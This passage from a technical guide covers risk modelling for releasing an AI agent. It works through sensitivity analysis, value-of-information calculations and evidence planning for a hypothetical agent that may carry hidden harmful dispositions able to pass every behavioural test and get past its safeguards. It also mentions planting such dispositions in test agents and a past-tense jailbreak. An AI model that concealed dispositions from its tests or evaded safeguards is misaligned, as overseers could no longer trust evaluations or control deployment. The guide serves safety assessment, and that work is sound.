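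Birnbaum importance measures how much the risk depends on whether a component works. With the other inputs at their means, it is 3.3 in 1,000 for s. This equals the mean risk under the shared-cause structure, since that structure assumes the safeguards always fail. The figure for h is 1.6 in 100, nearly five times higher, because the original model relies heavily on harmful dispositions being rare.

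Both measures need only one or two extra calculations for each input. But they treat the probabilities as known, so an input with a wide range gets the same score as one with a narrow range and the same mean. They also change one component at a time and can miss a cause that disables several together.

Shapley attribution explains a change in the level of risk. It comes from a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The analyst changes the inputs from their old values to their new ones in every possible order, records how much the logarithm of the risk moves when each input changes, and averages over the orders. When the model only multiplies its inputs, the order makes no difference:

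attribution to an input = ln(new mean ÷ old mean)

Suppose a new version of the agent doubles a, multiplies s by 1.5 and reduces h by a fifth. The risk rises by a factor of 2.4. The attributions are 0.69 to a, 0.41 to s and −0.22 to h. As shares of the sum of their absolute values, they are 52%, 31% and −17%. The shares don't show how large the change was, so a risk that barely moved could have the same shares as one that doubled.

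### What drives the uncertainty

The simplest way to rank sources of uncertainty is to change one input at a time. The analyst holds the others at their central values and calculates:

swing = (R with the input at its upper limit) − (R with the input at its lower limit)

A model with k inputs needs only 2k + 1 runs, and a bar chart of the swings, called a tornado diagram, is easy to read. In the company's original model, h moves the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, while a and s each move it between 3.3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000. No bar goes above the company's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the model gives a 9% chance that the risk does. The diagram leaves out combinations, such as an h of 6% with an a of 20%, in which neither input is at the top of its range but the risk exceeds the company's limit.

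The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents the possible inputs as a cube with one dimension per input. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches only points within the sphere that fits inside the cube, so it misses the corners. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs but only a quarter of one percent with ten, which leaves the rest of the space unexplored.

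Varying one input at a time is a sound method of sensitivity analysis if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever values the others take. But Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. About a third of the papers still varied one input at a time. Modellers like being able to trace a change in the result to a single input, and some may prefer not to find out how widely the results can vary.

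Rank correlation uses the draws from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, so it needs no further runs. The analyst ranks the N draws by the input and again by the risk. If d is the difference between a draw's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (N × (N² − 1))

In the original model, the rank correlation is about 0.82 for h and 0.38 for a and s. Rank correlation works for curved relationships as long as they keep going in the same direction. If the risk first falls and then rises as an input increases, the two effects can cancel out and leave the correlation close to zero. Water flow in a repository, which can both protect the containers and carry away waste, could behave like this. Rank correlation also can't show whether two inputs matter mainly in combination.

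Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result and can detect such combinations. They rest on the law of total variance. For a result Y and an input X:

variance of Y = variance of E(Y | X) + average of V(Y | X)

E(Y | X) is the mean of Y once X is known, and V(Y | X) is the variance that remains. The two indices are:

first-order index = variance of E(Y | X) ÷ variance of Y

total index = average of V(Y | all inputs except X) ÷ variance of Y

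The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the value of every input except X, so it includes X's interactions with other inputs.

The logarithm of the company's risk is a sum of three independent terms, so it has no interactions between inputs. In the original model, h accounts for 1.960 ÷ 2.852, or 69%, of the variance of log risk, and a and s account for 0.446 ÷ 2.852, or 16%, each. For the variance of the risk itself, however, the first-order index is 37% for h and 3% each for a and s. The other 56% comes from interactions, since a high value of one input matters most when the others are high too. The total indices are 91% for h and 38% each for a and s. They add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every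 input involved.

*sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) describes how to estimate both indices. The analyst draws two independent sets of N samples of the inputs, then makes one further set for each input by copying that input's values from the second set into a copy of the first. For k inputs, that takes N × (k + 2) runs, or 50,000 for three inputs and an N of 10,000. That many runs is easy with the company's formula but impractical with a model that takes an hour to run. Puy and colleagues also warn that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the results are very skewed.

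The standard division of the variance assumes independent inputs. Shapley effects extend it to correlated ones by applying the game-theory method to variance instead of to a change in risk:

Shapley effect = average, over every order of learning the inputs, of the share of variance explained by learning this one next

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. When the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, used about 730,000 runs to estimate the effects for a test function with only three inputs. They then got satisfactory estimates from a fast approximation fitted to 200 runs of the function, but precision fell quickly with fewer runs. A Shapley effect combines an input's own effect with its share of the interactions,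 so it doesn't show how much studying that input alone would reduce uncertainty.

### The choice of structure as an input

The rankings so far assume that the original model is right. To include uncertainty about the model's structure, the assessors can add a switch that selects the shared-cause model with probability 10% and the original model otherwise. They can then use the law of total variance to separate the variance between the two structures from the variance within them.

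On the log scale, the median is ten times higher under the shared cause, so the two means differ by ln 10:

between structures = 0.9 × 0.1 × (ln 10)² = 0.477

within structures = 0.9 × 2.852 + 0.1 × 2.406 = 2.807

share of the switch = 0.477 ÷ (0.477 + 2.807) = about 15%

For the risk itself, it is convenient to count in units of 1 in 10,000. The means are 4.16 and 33.3. The variance of a lognormal distribution is its mean squared times e^(σ²) − 1, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm, which gives about 283 for the original model and 11,190 for the shared cause:

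between structures = 0.9 × 0.1 × (33.3 − 4.16)² = 76

within structures = 0.9 × 283 + 0.1 × 11,190 = 1,374

share of the switch = 76 ÷ (76 + 1,374) = about 5%

The 5% first-order index understates how much the structure matters. Of the total variance of 1,374, 1,119 comes from the spread within the shared-cause structure, which is uncertainty about how bad things would be if that structure were right. None of this variance would exist if the assessors could rule out the shared cause, but only the total index counts it towards the switch.

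| Input | First-order, risk | Shapley effect, risk | Total, risk | First-order, log risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 21% | 52% | 89% | 60% |
| Choice of structure | 5% | 29% | 59% | 15% |
| a | 2% | 16% | 37% | 14% |
| s | 0.5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The switch ranks second in every column, so the order is much more stable than the percentages. The shared cause also accounts for 47% of the mean risk, which no column in the table shows.

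### Why the scale matters

When a distribution has a long upper tail, a few extreme results produce most of its variance. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, ran a model of a German repository for high-level waste 3,000 times. The 25 highest peak doses, or 0.83% of the runs, accounted for half of the variance. The company's risk is more extreme, since fewer than two draws in 10,000 account for half of the variance when both structures are included. A simulation of that size could therefore give quite different Sobol indices each time.

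The result is also sensitive to input probabilities above 1, which are impossible. Capping them at 1 barely changes the mean risk, but it removes more than a fifth of the variance and raises the switch's first-order share from 5% to nearly 7%.

Becker found that the choice of scale could change which input ranked first. In his model of a second repository, a seal could fail almost suddenly, after which the dose was typically 100 to 1,000 times higher. The seal's initial permeability largely determined whether it had failed by a given date, much as the company's switch determines whether the safeguards work. When Becker analysed the doses themselves, a different input ranked first for most of the period, with an index of at most 0.2. After he compressed the high values, the seal's initial permeability ranked first, with a peak index between 0.3 and 0.38.

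Taking logarithms isn't always the answer. It gives a rise from one in a billion to one in a million the same weight as a rise from one in a million to 1 in 1,000, though only the second would matter to the company. A result of zero has no logarithm either, and most runs of Becker's first model released nothing. One of his alternatives is:

transformed result = log₂(1 + result ÷ threshold)

This leaves results far below the threshold close to zero and compresses those far above it. The company could use its limit as the threshold, but that is still a choice, and it affects the ranking.

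Borgonovo's delta avoids the choice between risk and log risk. It compares the whole distribution of the result before and after somebody learns an input:

delta = ½ × average, over the input's possible values, of the area between the two density curves

A delta of 0 means the input makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, prove that rescaling the result, for example by taking logarithms, leaves delta unchanged. They also argue that variance can be a misleading measure of what someone has learned. In one of their examples, learning the exact value of an input raises the variance from 11.18 to 12.58. Likewise, if the company discovered that the shared cause was real, the variance of its risk would rise nearly eightfold, even though it had resolved its main structural doubt.

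In the original model, delta is about 0.42 for h and 0.14 for a and s. An analyst can estimate it from the same simulation as the first-order indices, though comparing whole distributions takes more draws than comparing averages. Delta doesn't divide the uncertainty into shares or show whether learning the input would raise or lower the risk. It is also low for unlikely alternatives. The delta for the company's switch is about 0.09 and could not exceed 0.18 however different the two structures were, because in nine cases out of ten the assessors would learn only that the model they already favoured was right.

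A large delta may also reflect changes far below the limit. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) deals with this by applying the index to whether the result exceeds a threshold. For the company's switch, this version of the index is about 0.07. The chance of exceeding the limit is 13% overall. It would fall to 9% if the assessors ruled out the shared cause and rise to 50% if they confirmed it.

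### SaferAI's two rankings

Murray and colleagues used Shapley attribution and Borgonovo's delta in their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their models multiply four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack.

Shapley attribution of the change in expected damage due to AI showed no consistent driver. A factor that accounted for much of the change in one scenario could be insignificant in another or reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The chance of success was also divided into the steps of an attack. With the AI systems of late 2025, gaining initial access to the target was one of the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share in others.

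Some of the negative shares may reflect the estimates more than the attacks. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the same narrow, symmetrical intervals from simulated experts that helped lower the total risk in two scenarios. Shapley attribution counts a lower mean as a real reduction in risk, whatever caused it.

Using Borgonovo's delta, they found that none of the four factors alone is enough to explain the distribution of total risk. They take this as a sign that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. That may be true in their models, but it doesn't follow from the finding. In the company's original model, h can't explain the distribution alone either, yet its delta is three times as large as those of a and s.

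Shapley attribution and delta could give opposite rankings without either being wrong. Suppose experts agree that AI exactly doubles the number of attempts. They disagree widely about the damage from each attack, but their average estimate is the same as it was without AI. Shapley attribution would attribute the whole increase in risk to the number of attempts, while delta would give that factor a score of zero and the damage a high score. Readers need the Shapley ranking to see what AI has changed and the delta ranking to see which estimates are shaky.

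### How a ranking can mislead

An interval that is too narrow makes its own input look less important and all the others look more important. Fixing the earthquake hazard curve at Yucca Mountain was the extreme case, because it gave that input an interval of zero width. If the company's assessors should have allowed s to vary by a factor of ten either way rather than three, its share of the variance of log risk would rise from 16% to 45%, the same as h's. They can test the ranking by widening each interval in turn and noting how wide it must be before the order changes. Saltelli and colleagues recommend looking for ranges that somebody has inflated or deflated, since a modeller may be tempted to adjust the inputs until the result looks acceptable.

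Ignoring correlation between inputs can understate or overstate their contributions to risk. Suppose the assessors' uncertainties about a and s have a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, so that learning a was high would lead them to expect a high s. The Shapley effects on log risk would then be 20% each for a and s, and 59% for h. A ranking that ignored the correlation would give a and s only 16% each. If the correlation were −0.5, their Shapley effects would be 9% each, and the same ranking would overstate them.

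First-order indices aren't a safe substitute here. With the positive correlation, they would be 30% each for a and s and 59% for h, which adds up to about 120% because the contribution a and s share is counted twice. The assessors can instead treat a and s as a single input or use Shapley effects. However, Iooss and Prieur show that an input the model doesn't use can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one the model does use. With a correlation of 0.8 and only one influential input, the unused input's Shapley effect is 32%. Its total index is zero, so comparing the two measures reveals the problem.

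A structure that nobody has included gets a share of zero, which makes every input in the model look more important than it is. Adding the switch reduced h's share of the variance of log risk from 69% to 60%. The assessors can add a switch for each structural assumption in their register. Where they can't describe an alternative, they can include a discrepancy term, which allows for unexplained error in the model. In the original model, a discrepancy term of a factor of ten either way would account for 41% of the variance, the same as h. If a plausible discrepancy contributes as much as the leading input, the assessors shouldn't treat that input as the main source of uncertainty. These methods can't detect a route to harm that nobody has thought of, although the assessors can allow for one when they set the size of the discrepancy term.

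A combined ranking also understates an input that matters under only one structure. The safeguards' miss rate accounts for 16% of the variance of log risk in the original model and none under the shared cause, so its 11% share in the combined ranking is wrong under either structure. The effect is much stronger for an input that appears only in an unlikely structure. Suppose the shared-cause model had one more input, uncertain by a factor of ten either way. It would account for 45% of the variance of log risk within that structure, but in the combined ranking its first-order share would be less than 1% and its total index only about 6%. Ranking the inputs within each structure before combining them would show that this input matters as much as h if the shared cause is real.

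## Choosing which evidence to collect first

Murray and colleagues suggest in their methodology paper that a risk model can show where the largest uncertainties are and where further evaluation would have the greatest impact. These can differ. Suppose the chance that somebody steals the company's agent and causes a catastrophe with it is between one in a billion and one in a million. That 1,000-fold range is wider than the range for any input in the company's model. But even one in a million is only a thousandth of the company's limit, so a study of theft alone is unlikely to change the decision.

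Evidence is worth collecting if it could change the decision, would arrive in time to do so, and has an expected benefit that outweighs the resources needed to collect it. Even a study of a very uncertain input can fail all three tests.

### The value of perfect knowledge

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide which medical research to fund. It compares the best decision somebody could make after learning something with the best decision they can make now. To use it, the company has to put benefits and losses on one scale. Suppose deployment brings a benefit of 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1,000 units. (These values are invented, as are the costs of the studies below.) Then:

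net benefit of deploying = 1 − 1,000 × risk

net benefit of not deploying = 0

The company breaks even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is also its limit. With a weight of 10% on the shared cause, the mean risk is 7.1 in 10,000. The expected net benefit of deploying is then 0.29, so the company would deploy on current knowledge.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard definitions. The expected value of perfect information is what the company would gain on average if it learned every uncertain input before deciding:

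value of perfect information = average of (best net benefit, knowing all inputs) − best average net benefit now

For the company this is about 0.42. It covers h, a, s and the choice of structure, but not aleatory uncertainty.

The value of perfect information about one input, X, is similar, except that the others stay uncertain:

value of knowing X = average over X of (best average net benefit, given X) − best average net benefit now

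Since the company would deploy now, learning an input helps only if it would make the company hold back. Take h. With the other inputs at their averages, deployment stops being worthwhile when h is above 3.8%. There is a 17% chance of that, and in those cases deploying would lose about 1.8 units on average. Multiplying the two gives a value of 0.31. (Capping h at 1, to remove impossible probabilities, lowers this to 0.30.)

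| Input | What would stop deployment | Chance of that | Value of knowing the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h is above 3.8% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Choice of structure | The shared cause is real | 10% | 0.23 |
| a | a is above 18% | 20% | 0.10 |
| s | s is above 22% | 12% | 0.035 |

In the original model, a and s had equal shares of the variance. Here, evidence about a is worth three times as much as evidence about s, because a matters under both structures and s matters under only one. If the original model were certainly right, evidence about either parameter would be worth about 0.02.

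The four values add up to more than 0.42 because they overlap. Learning that h is high and learning that the shared cause is real could each stop the same bad deployment, so adding the values counts the benefit of avoiding it more than once.

Variance is the right guide for someone who only wants an accurate estimate, but an assessor deciding whether to deploy needs to calculate how much the evidence is expected to improve that decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats estimation as a separate problem, in which the value of learning an input is the expected reduction in the variance of the result. Its example is estimating how many strokes a policy would prevent when it is uncertain how much fine-particle pollution comes from transport. Dividing the expected reduction by the total variance gives the first-order Sobol index.

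### Calculating it for a larger model

The company's model is simple enough for a formula. For a larger model, the obvious method is a two-loop simulation that varies the input of interest in the outer loop and all the other inputs in the inner loop. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, describe a typical medical model that would need 1,000 outer loops, 1,000 inner loops for each outer loop, and 10,000 simulated patients for each inner loop, or 10 billion runs.

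Their shortcut reuses the draws from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, so it needs no new runs of the model. For each option, the analyst plots the net benefit of every draw against the input of interest and fits a flexible curve through the points. The curve estimates the average net benefit at each value of the input. In the company's case, the analyst would replace the curve's negative values with zero, because the company wouldn't deploy there. The analyst would then average the results over the draws and subtract the 0.29 the company can already expect. The method also works for groups of inputs and for correlated inputs.

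The method needs a curve that fits well. The company's risk has such a long upper tail that a few extreme draws could distort the curve, so the analyst should check the answer with a second set of draws.

When we doubt a model's structure but have no specific alternative, there is no switch between models whose setting we could learn. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, handle this by adding discrepancy terms inside the model and using them to derive the expected value of improving it. If the company's original model could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, removing that error completely would be worth about 0.04.

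### The value of a study that can be wrong

No real study gives perfect knowledge. The expected value of sample information allows for that by averaging over the results a study might produce:

value of a study = average over possible results of (best average net benefit, given the result) − best average net benefit now

Subtracting the study's cost gives its expected net benefit.

Suppose a study identifies the right structure only 80% of the time. It would indicate a shared cause in 26% of cases, correctly in 8% and wrongly in 18%. After that result, the weight on the shared cause would rise from 10% to 8 ÷ 26, or 31%, and the expected net benefit of deploying would be −0.31. The company would avoid that loss by not deploying, so the study is worth 0.26 × 0.31, or about 0.08. This is roughly a third of the value of knowing the structure for certain.

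A study's value falls quickly as its accuracy drops. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth 0.16, and one that was right less than 69% of the time would be worth nothing. Even after a warning from such a study, the weight would stay below the break-even figure of 20%, so the company would deploy regardless of the result.

*Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) extends the regression method to more complicated studies. The analyst simulates the data that the study would produce for each draw of the inputs, reduces each dataset to a summary such as a failure rate, and fits the curve to these summaries. The two-loop alternative would have taken 7.5 and 37.5 days of computing in two published analyses, which helps explain why few funders have used such calculations.

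Strong and colleagues assume that the study causes no delay and that a decision-maker can reverse the decision without loss. An AI company can't assume either. If the structural study delayed release by a year, the company would lose a fifth of its five-year benefit in the 74% of cases where it went on to deploy. The average loss would be 0.15, nearly twice the study's value, unless the shorter period of use also reduced the risk. Deploying first and studying later avoids the delay, but the study's warning could come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

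Sometimes the data can no longer be improved. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* analyses a cancer trial that was still recording how long patients lived (overall survival) but had finished recording how long they went without their disease progressing. Its calculation therefore concentrates on overall survival, where more follow-up could still add information.

### Adding the costs

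Suppose the company can choose from four studies:

| Study | Value | Cost | Value ÷ cost | Value − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that narrow h from a factor of ten either way to a factor of three | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| A study of the structure that is right 80% of the time | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Trials that narrow a from a factor of three to a factor of two | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.8 | −0.02 |
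| Enough staged attempts to settle s | 0.035 | 0.025 | 1.4 | 0.01 |

The order is *h*, structure, *a*, *s* by value alone, and structure, *s*, *h*, *a* by value divided by cost. The trials of *a* drop from third place to last and aren't worth running, although *a* is more useful to know than *s*. Value minus cost is the better measure for choosing a single study, while value divided by cost is more useful for spreading a limited budget over many small ones. Because the values overlap, the company should recalculate them after each result.

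The burden of an evaluation includes more than money. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) counts the work of developing the evaluation, the computing and staff time to run it, and interference such as access to sensitive parts of a model. It proposes that when two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. It also argues that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is. The value-of-information figure is a single metric, but it measures how useful a test is for only one decision. It leaves out any help the test would provide with the company's next agent, so the assessors should add that benefit separately.

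### Ordering doubts in the safety argument

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if sustained, would undermine a claim in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues propose a way to order defeaters that doesn't require a risk model. Developers start with any defeater that threatens the logical soundness of the argument. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes could make earlier work on other doubts useless. The remaining defeaters get a score:

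score = (weight × probability + weight × impact) ÷ (weight × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the developers refuted the doubt. Effort is a subjective rating. All three range from 0 to 1 and are weighted separately, so an understaffed team can give more weight to effort.

Their example concerns a claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. One defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for many weeks in the past. The other is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. With hypothetical values and all weights set to 1:

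| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers ignore the procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developers would investigate detection first. But the formula adds probability and impact, so a doubt can score well even if it has no impact. A third defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no impact would score 1.5 and go to the top of the list, even though its value of information would be zero. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and recommend testing how the weights affect the order. Multiplying probability by impact would stop doubts with no impact from scoring well, but the product would still combine the chance of sustaining a doubt with the effect of refuting it.

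The scheme also treats defeaters as independent, but Barrett and colleagues point out that one test might resolve two doubts, or fixing one problem might make another irrelevant. A value-of-information calculation can account for both effects if the model includes them.

The larger difference is that value of information can justify leaving a doubt alone, if no likely answer would change the decision. Under Assurance 2.0, the score only sets the order in which developers address defeaters. They must still refute each one, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt.

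Each method covers a weakness in the other. A value-of-information ranking is useful only if the model's logic is sound. In the company's case, the shared cause casts doubt on the step from "the safeguards catch most staged attempts" to "the safeguards would catch this agent". Barrett and colleagues' first rule would therefore put it ahead of h, even though h has the higher value of information. It makes sense to screen with their first two rules, then rank whatever is left by value and cost.

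### What each kind of AI evidence can settle

A study can have a high value on paper only if somebody knows how to carry it out. The main kinds of evidence about AI systems reduce different uncertainties:

| Evidence | Uncertainty it can reduce |
|---|---|
| Larger test sets | Parameter: how often known failures happen under test conditions |
| Tests under varied conditions | Structure: whether behaviour depends on features that differ in real use |
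| Models trained to have a known flaw | Parameter: how often a test finds the flaw. Structure: whether the flaw also gets past the safeguards |
| Interpretability | Parameter: h. Structure: why an agent passes its tests |
| Uplift trials | Parameter: how much an AI system helps people carry out an attack |
| Staged release | Parameter: failure rates in real use. Structure and completeness: failures nobody tested for |

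Testing for rarer failures requires larger test sets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should lower the odds that a system's failure rate is worrying rather than acceptable. It divides the chance of that result at the worrying rate by the chance at the acceptable rate, which is half the worrying rate in the paper's main example. If the worrying rate is 1%, 520 prompts without a failure, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, cut the odds nearly fourteenfold. If the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000, the same result cuts the odds by less than 3%, and a tenfold cut would take about 46,000 prompts.

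How much evidence someone needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a system is unsafe, and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 clean trials at the 1% rate and 9,204 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. These figures depend on the assumed failure rates and on the trials being independent. They apply only to uncertainty about the failure rate, not to a choice between model structures that both predict a clean result.

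**Tests under varied conditions.** Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers write. But without some assumption connecting test prompts to real ones, finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

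Developers can test such an assumption by changing the features that might matter, such as wording, conversation length or the available tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. One result like that can refute the assumption that wording doesn't matter, but if the model's behavior doesn't change, the tests support the assumption only for the features developers varied.

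A test that finds no problem is hard to interpret unless we know how often it detects problems that exist. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model trained to have the dangerous capability. If a team of testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. An ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to match that, taking 1 in 1,000 as the worrying failure rate. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative. According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how many of them their tests catch.

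The company could study the shared cause in the same way, by training twenty agents with different hidden dispositions, keeping the ones that pass its tests, and having them try to get past the safeguards. About one attempt in eight should succeed on average under the original structure, compared with all of them under the shared cause. The company might trust the answer only 80% of the time, mainly because a planted disposition may not behave like one that arises by accident in training.

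Interpretability methods examine an agent's internal workings and don't depend on how it chooses to behave, so they could still work when the shared cause defeats every behavioural test. They need the same calibration. Suppose a method detects 80% of planted dispositions and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound agents. A clean result would then cut the odds of a disposition by a factor of four, lowering an h of 1% to about 0.25%. If natural dispositions look different inside the agent from planted ones, the true factor could be close to 1. Kaur calculates a limit on the strength of evidence from test sets and suggests that researchers could do the same for interpretability, but she does not do so herself.

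An uplift trial gives some participants access to an AI system and compares them with others who work without it. It informs models of misuse, so it wouldn't help with the company's h, a or s. Murray and colleagues describe 2025 work by Righetti and Halstead that starts from imaginary trial results. One question is how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Answers to such questions show, before anyone pays for a trial, whether it could change a decision. They also determine how many participants it needs. For example, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the usual statistical standards takes about 200 people in each group.

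Some failures appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones. A staged release, which starts with a few customers, can reveal such differences, but only if the developer plans the data collection in advance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures, and about how much use produced them, may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. A first stage without incidents is also weak evidence about an agent that waits for a better opportunity to cause harm. A catastrophe could also happen during the first stage, so the developer has to subtract that risk from the value of what it expects to learn.

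### When the model behind the calculation is wrong

A critic could call this exercise circular, because the assessors calculate a study's value with the same model and structure weights that the study is meant to check. An error in the weights therefore also distorts the choice of study.

The value of a study can depend heavily on how much weight somebody already gives the shared cause. At a weight of 10%, the 80% study is worth 0.08. At 5%, it is worth nothing, because even a warning would leave the weight below 20% and the company would still deploy. At 30%, it is worth 0.19, because the company wouldn't deploy on current knowledge and a reassuring result would let it go ahead.

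Iskandar proposes calculating a study's value under every probability distribution that the evidence allows. The study is worth doing if its value exceeds its cost under all of them, and not worth doing if this is true under none. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on the assumptions. At a cost of 0.01, the structural study is worth doing at any weight between about 6% and 49%. With weights from 5% to 30%, the conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions, because the study is not worth its cost at weights below about 6%.

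Checking only the ends of the range can miss the highest value. Knowing the structure for certain is worth 0.02 at a weight of 1% and 0.35 at 40%, but 0.47 at 20%, where the decision is most finely balanced. In one of Iskandar's examples, the highest value for any single distribution on the list was £349, while a mixture of them gave £514.

Iskandar also considers decision-makers who judge each option by its worst expected result. If their weights range from 5% to 30%, they would not deploy the agent now. Knowing the structure would be worth 0.41 to them, but 0.23 to someone who used the single weight of 10%. The rule for handling disagreement changes the value of a study, so the company should choose the rule before it sees the figures.

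The calculations so far give no value to searching for a route to harm that every distribution omits. The reserve for unmodelled routes partly corrects this. Suppose the assessors assign a 2% probability to a missing route that would carry a risk of 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 9 in 10,000, so the company would still deploy. If the route exists, deploying loses at least 9 units. A search with a 50% chance of finding it is therefore worth about 0.02 × 0.5 × 9, or 0.09, slightly more than the structural study.

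The 2% is a guess, so the calculated value of the search is also a guess. It would be safer for the company to set aside a fixed share of its evidence budget for structural tests and searches for missing routes, without ranking them against other studies by calculated value. A developer that ranks every study using the current model will keep choosing studies that refine that model. The size of the share is a matter of judgement.

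### Cheap studies with reassuring answers

A developer that wants to release its product has a reason to prefer studies that are cheap and unlikely to produce evidence against release. The calculation offers some protection against this because it assigns zero value to a study that could only reassure a company already planning to deploy. All of the structural study's value comes from the 26% chance of a warning.

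The protection fails if the developer chooses the inputs. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, but the company counts only the 100 it would bear itself and ignores the 900 that would fall on other people. Even if the shared cause were real, the expected loss would be 0.33, which is less than the benefit of 1. The company would deploy whatever the structural study found, so the study would be worth nothing to it. The same is true for any loss below about 300 units. A regulator, or someone else who represents the people at risk, should therefore set the loss, and someone with no stake in the release should decide how to spend the reserved budget.

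Registering predictions beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Kaur recommends publicly recording the harm categories, the failure rate the test could detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a statement of which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as a redesign or a decision not to release.

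For a structural test, the assessors should also write down the probability of each result under each structure. In the trial with planted dispositions, about one attempt in eight should succeed under the original structure, and all should succeed under the shared cause. If fifteen out of twenty succeed, neither prediction was right, and the written predictions prevent the company from claiming afterwards that it expected this result. A public register also shows which studies were started but never reported. It can't stop a developer from choosing uninformative studies, which is another reason to give part of the budget to somebody else.

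### When to stop

The company can stop collecting evidence when no remaining study that could produce results in time is worth more than it costs. It should first finish the reserved structural tests and deal with every defeater that threatens the argument's soundness.

Suppose the company runs the structural study first, because it is cheap and has the highest net value. If the result is reassuring, the weight on the shared cause falls from 10% to 2.7%. The audits of h are then worth 0.14, less than their cost of 0.20, and the other two studies aren't worth their costs either. Repeating the structural study would be pointless, since a warning from a second study would only bring the weight back to 10%, and the company would still deploy at that weight. The company can therefore stop collecting evidence if it has met the other two conditions.

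If the study gives a warning, the weight rises to 31% and the company should not deploy as things stand. Measuring s with staged attempts becomes worthless, because the mean risk would exceed the limit even if the safeguards never missed an attempt under the original structure. But the audits of h are now worth 0.39, since they could show that hidden dispositions are rare enough for deployment to be acceptable. The audits would have to use methods that the shared cause doesn't defeat, or they would miss the same agents the original tests missed.

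The company gains about 0.12 on average after costs if it runs the cheap study first and audits only after a warning, compared with 0.06 if it runs the audits alone.

Assessors with different structure weights may want to stop at different times. One who began at 30% would still be at about 10% after one reassuring result, and would want a second, independent study. At a cost of 0.01, the company might as well run it. To avoid arguing indefinitely, the assessors should agree on a range of weights before the first study and continue until no weight in that range would justify another.

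A company may run out of worthwhile studies before it has shown that the agent is safe. If the mean risk is above the limit at that point, the company should not deploy the agent. If the answer still depends on the choice of weight within the agreed range, the company hasn't supported its claim. It should then hold the agent back or find a more limited use for which the claim holds across the whole range.

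## Reporting, reviewing and updating the case

Executives, board members or a regulator may decide whether to release the agent, and most of them will not have built the risk model. If they see only the company's average risk of 7.1 in 10,000, they can tell that it is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but not that nearly half of it comes from a model structure the assessors weighted at only 10%.

A useful report gives the mean risk under each model structure before giving any average across structures. It states the structure weights, who set them and when. It also gives the break-even weight, above which the claim fails, so that readers who would have chosen other weights can check whether the claim still holds. Finally, it ranks the uncertain inputs and lists any that the assessors did not vary.

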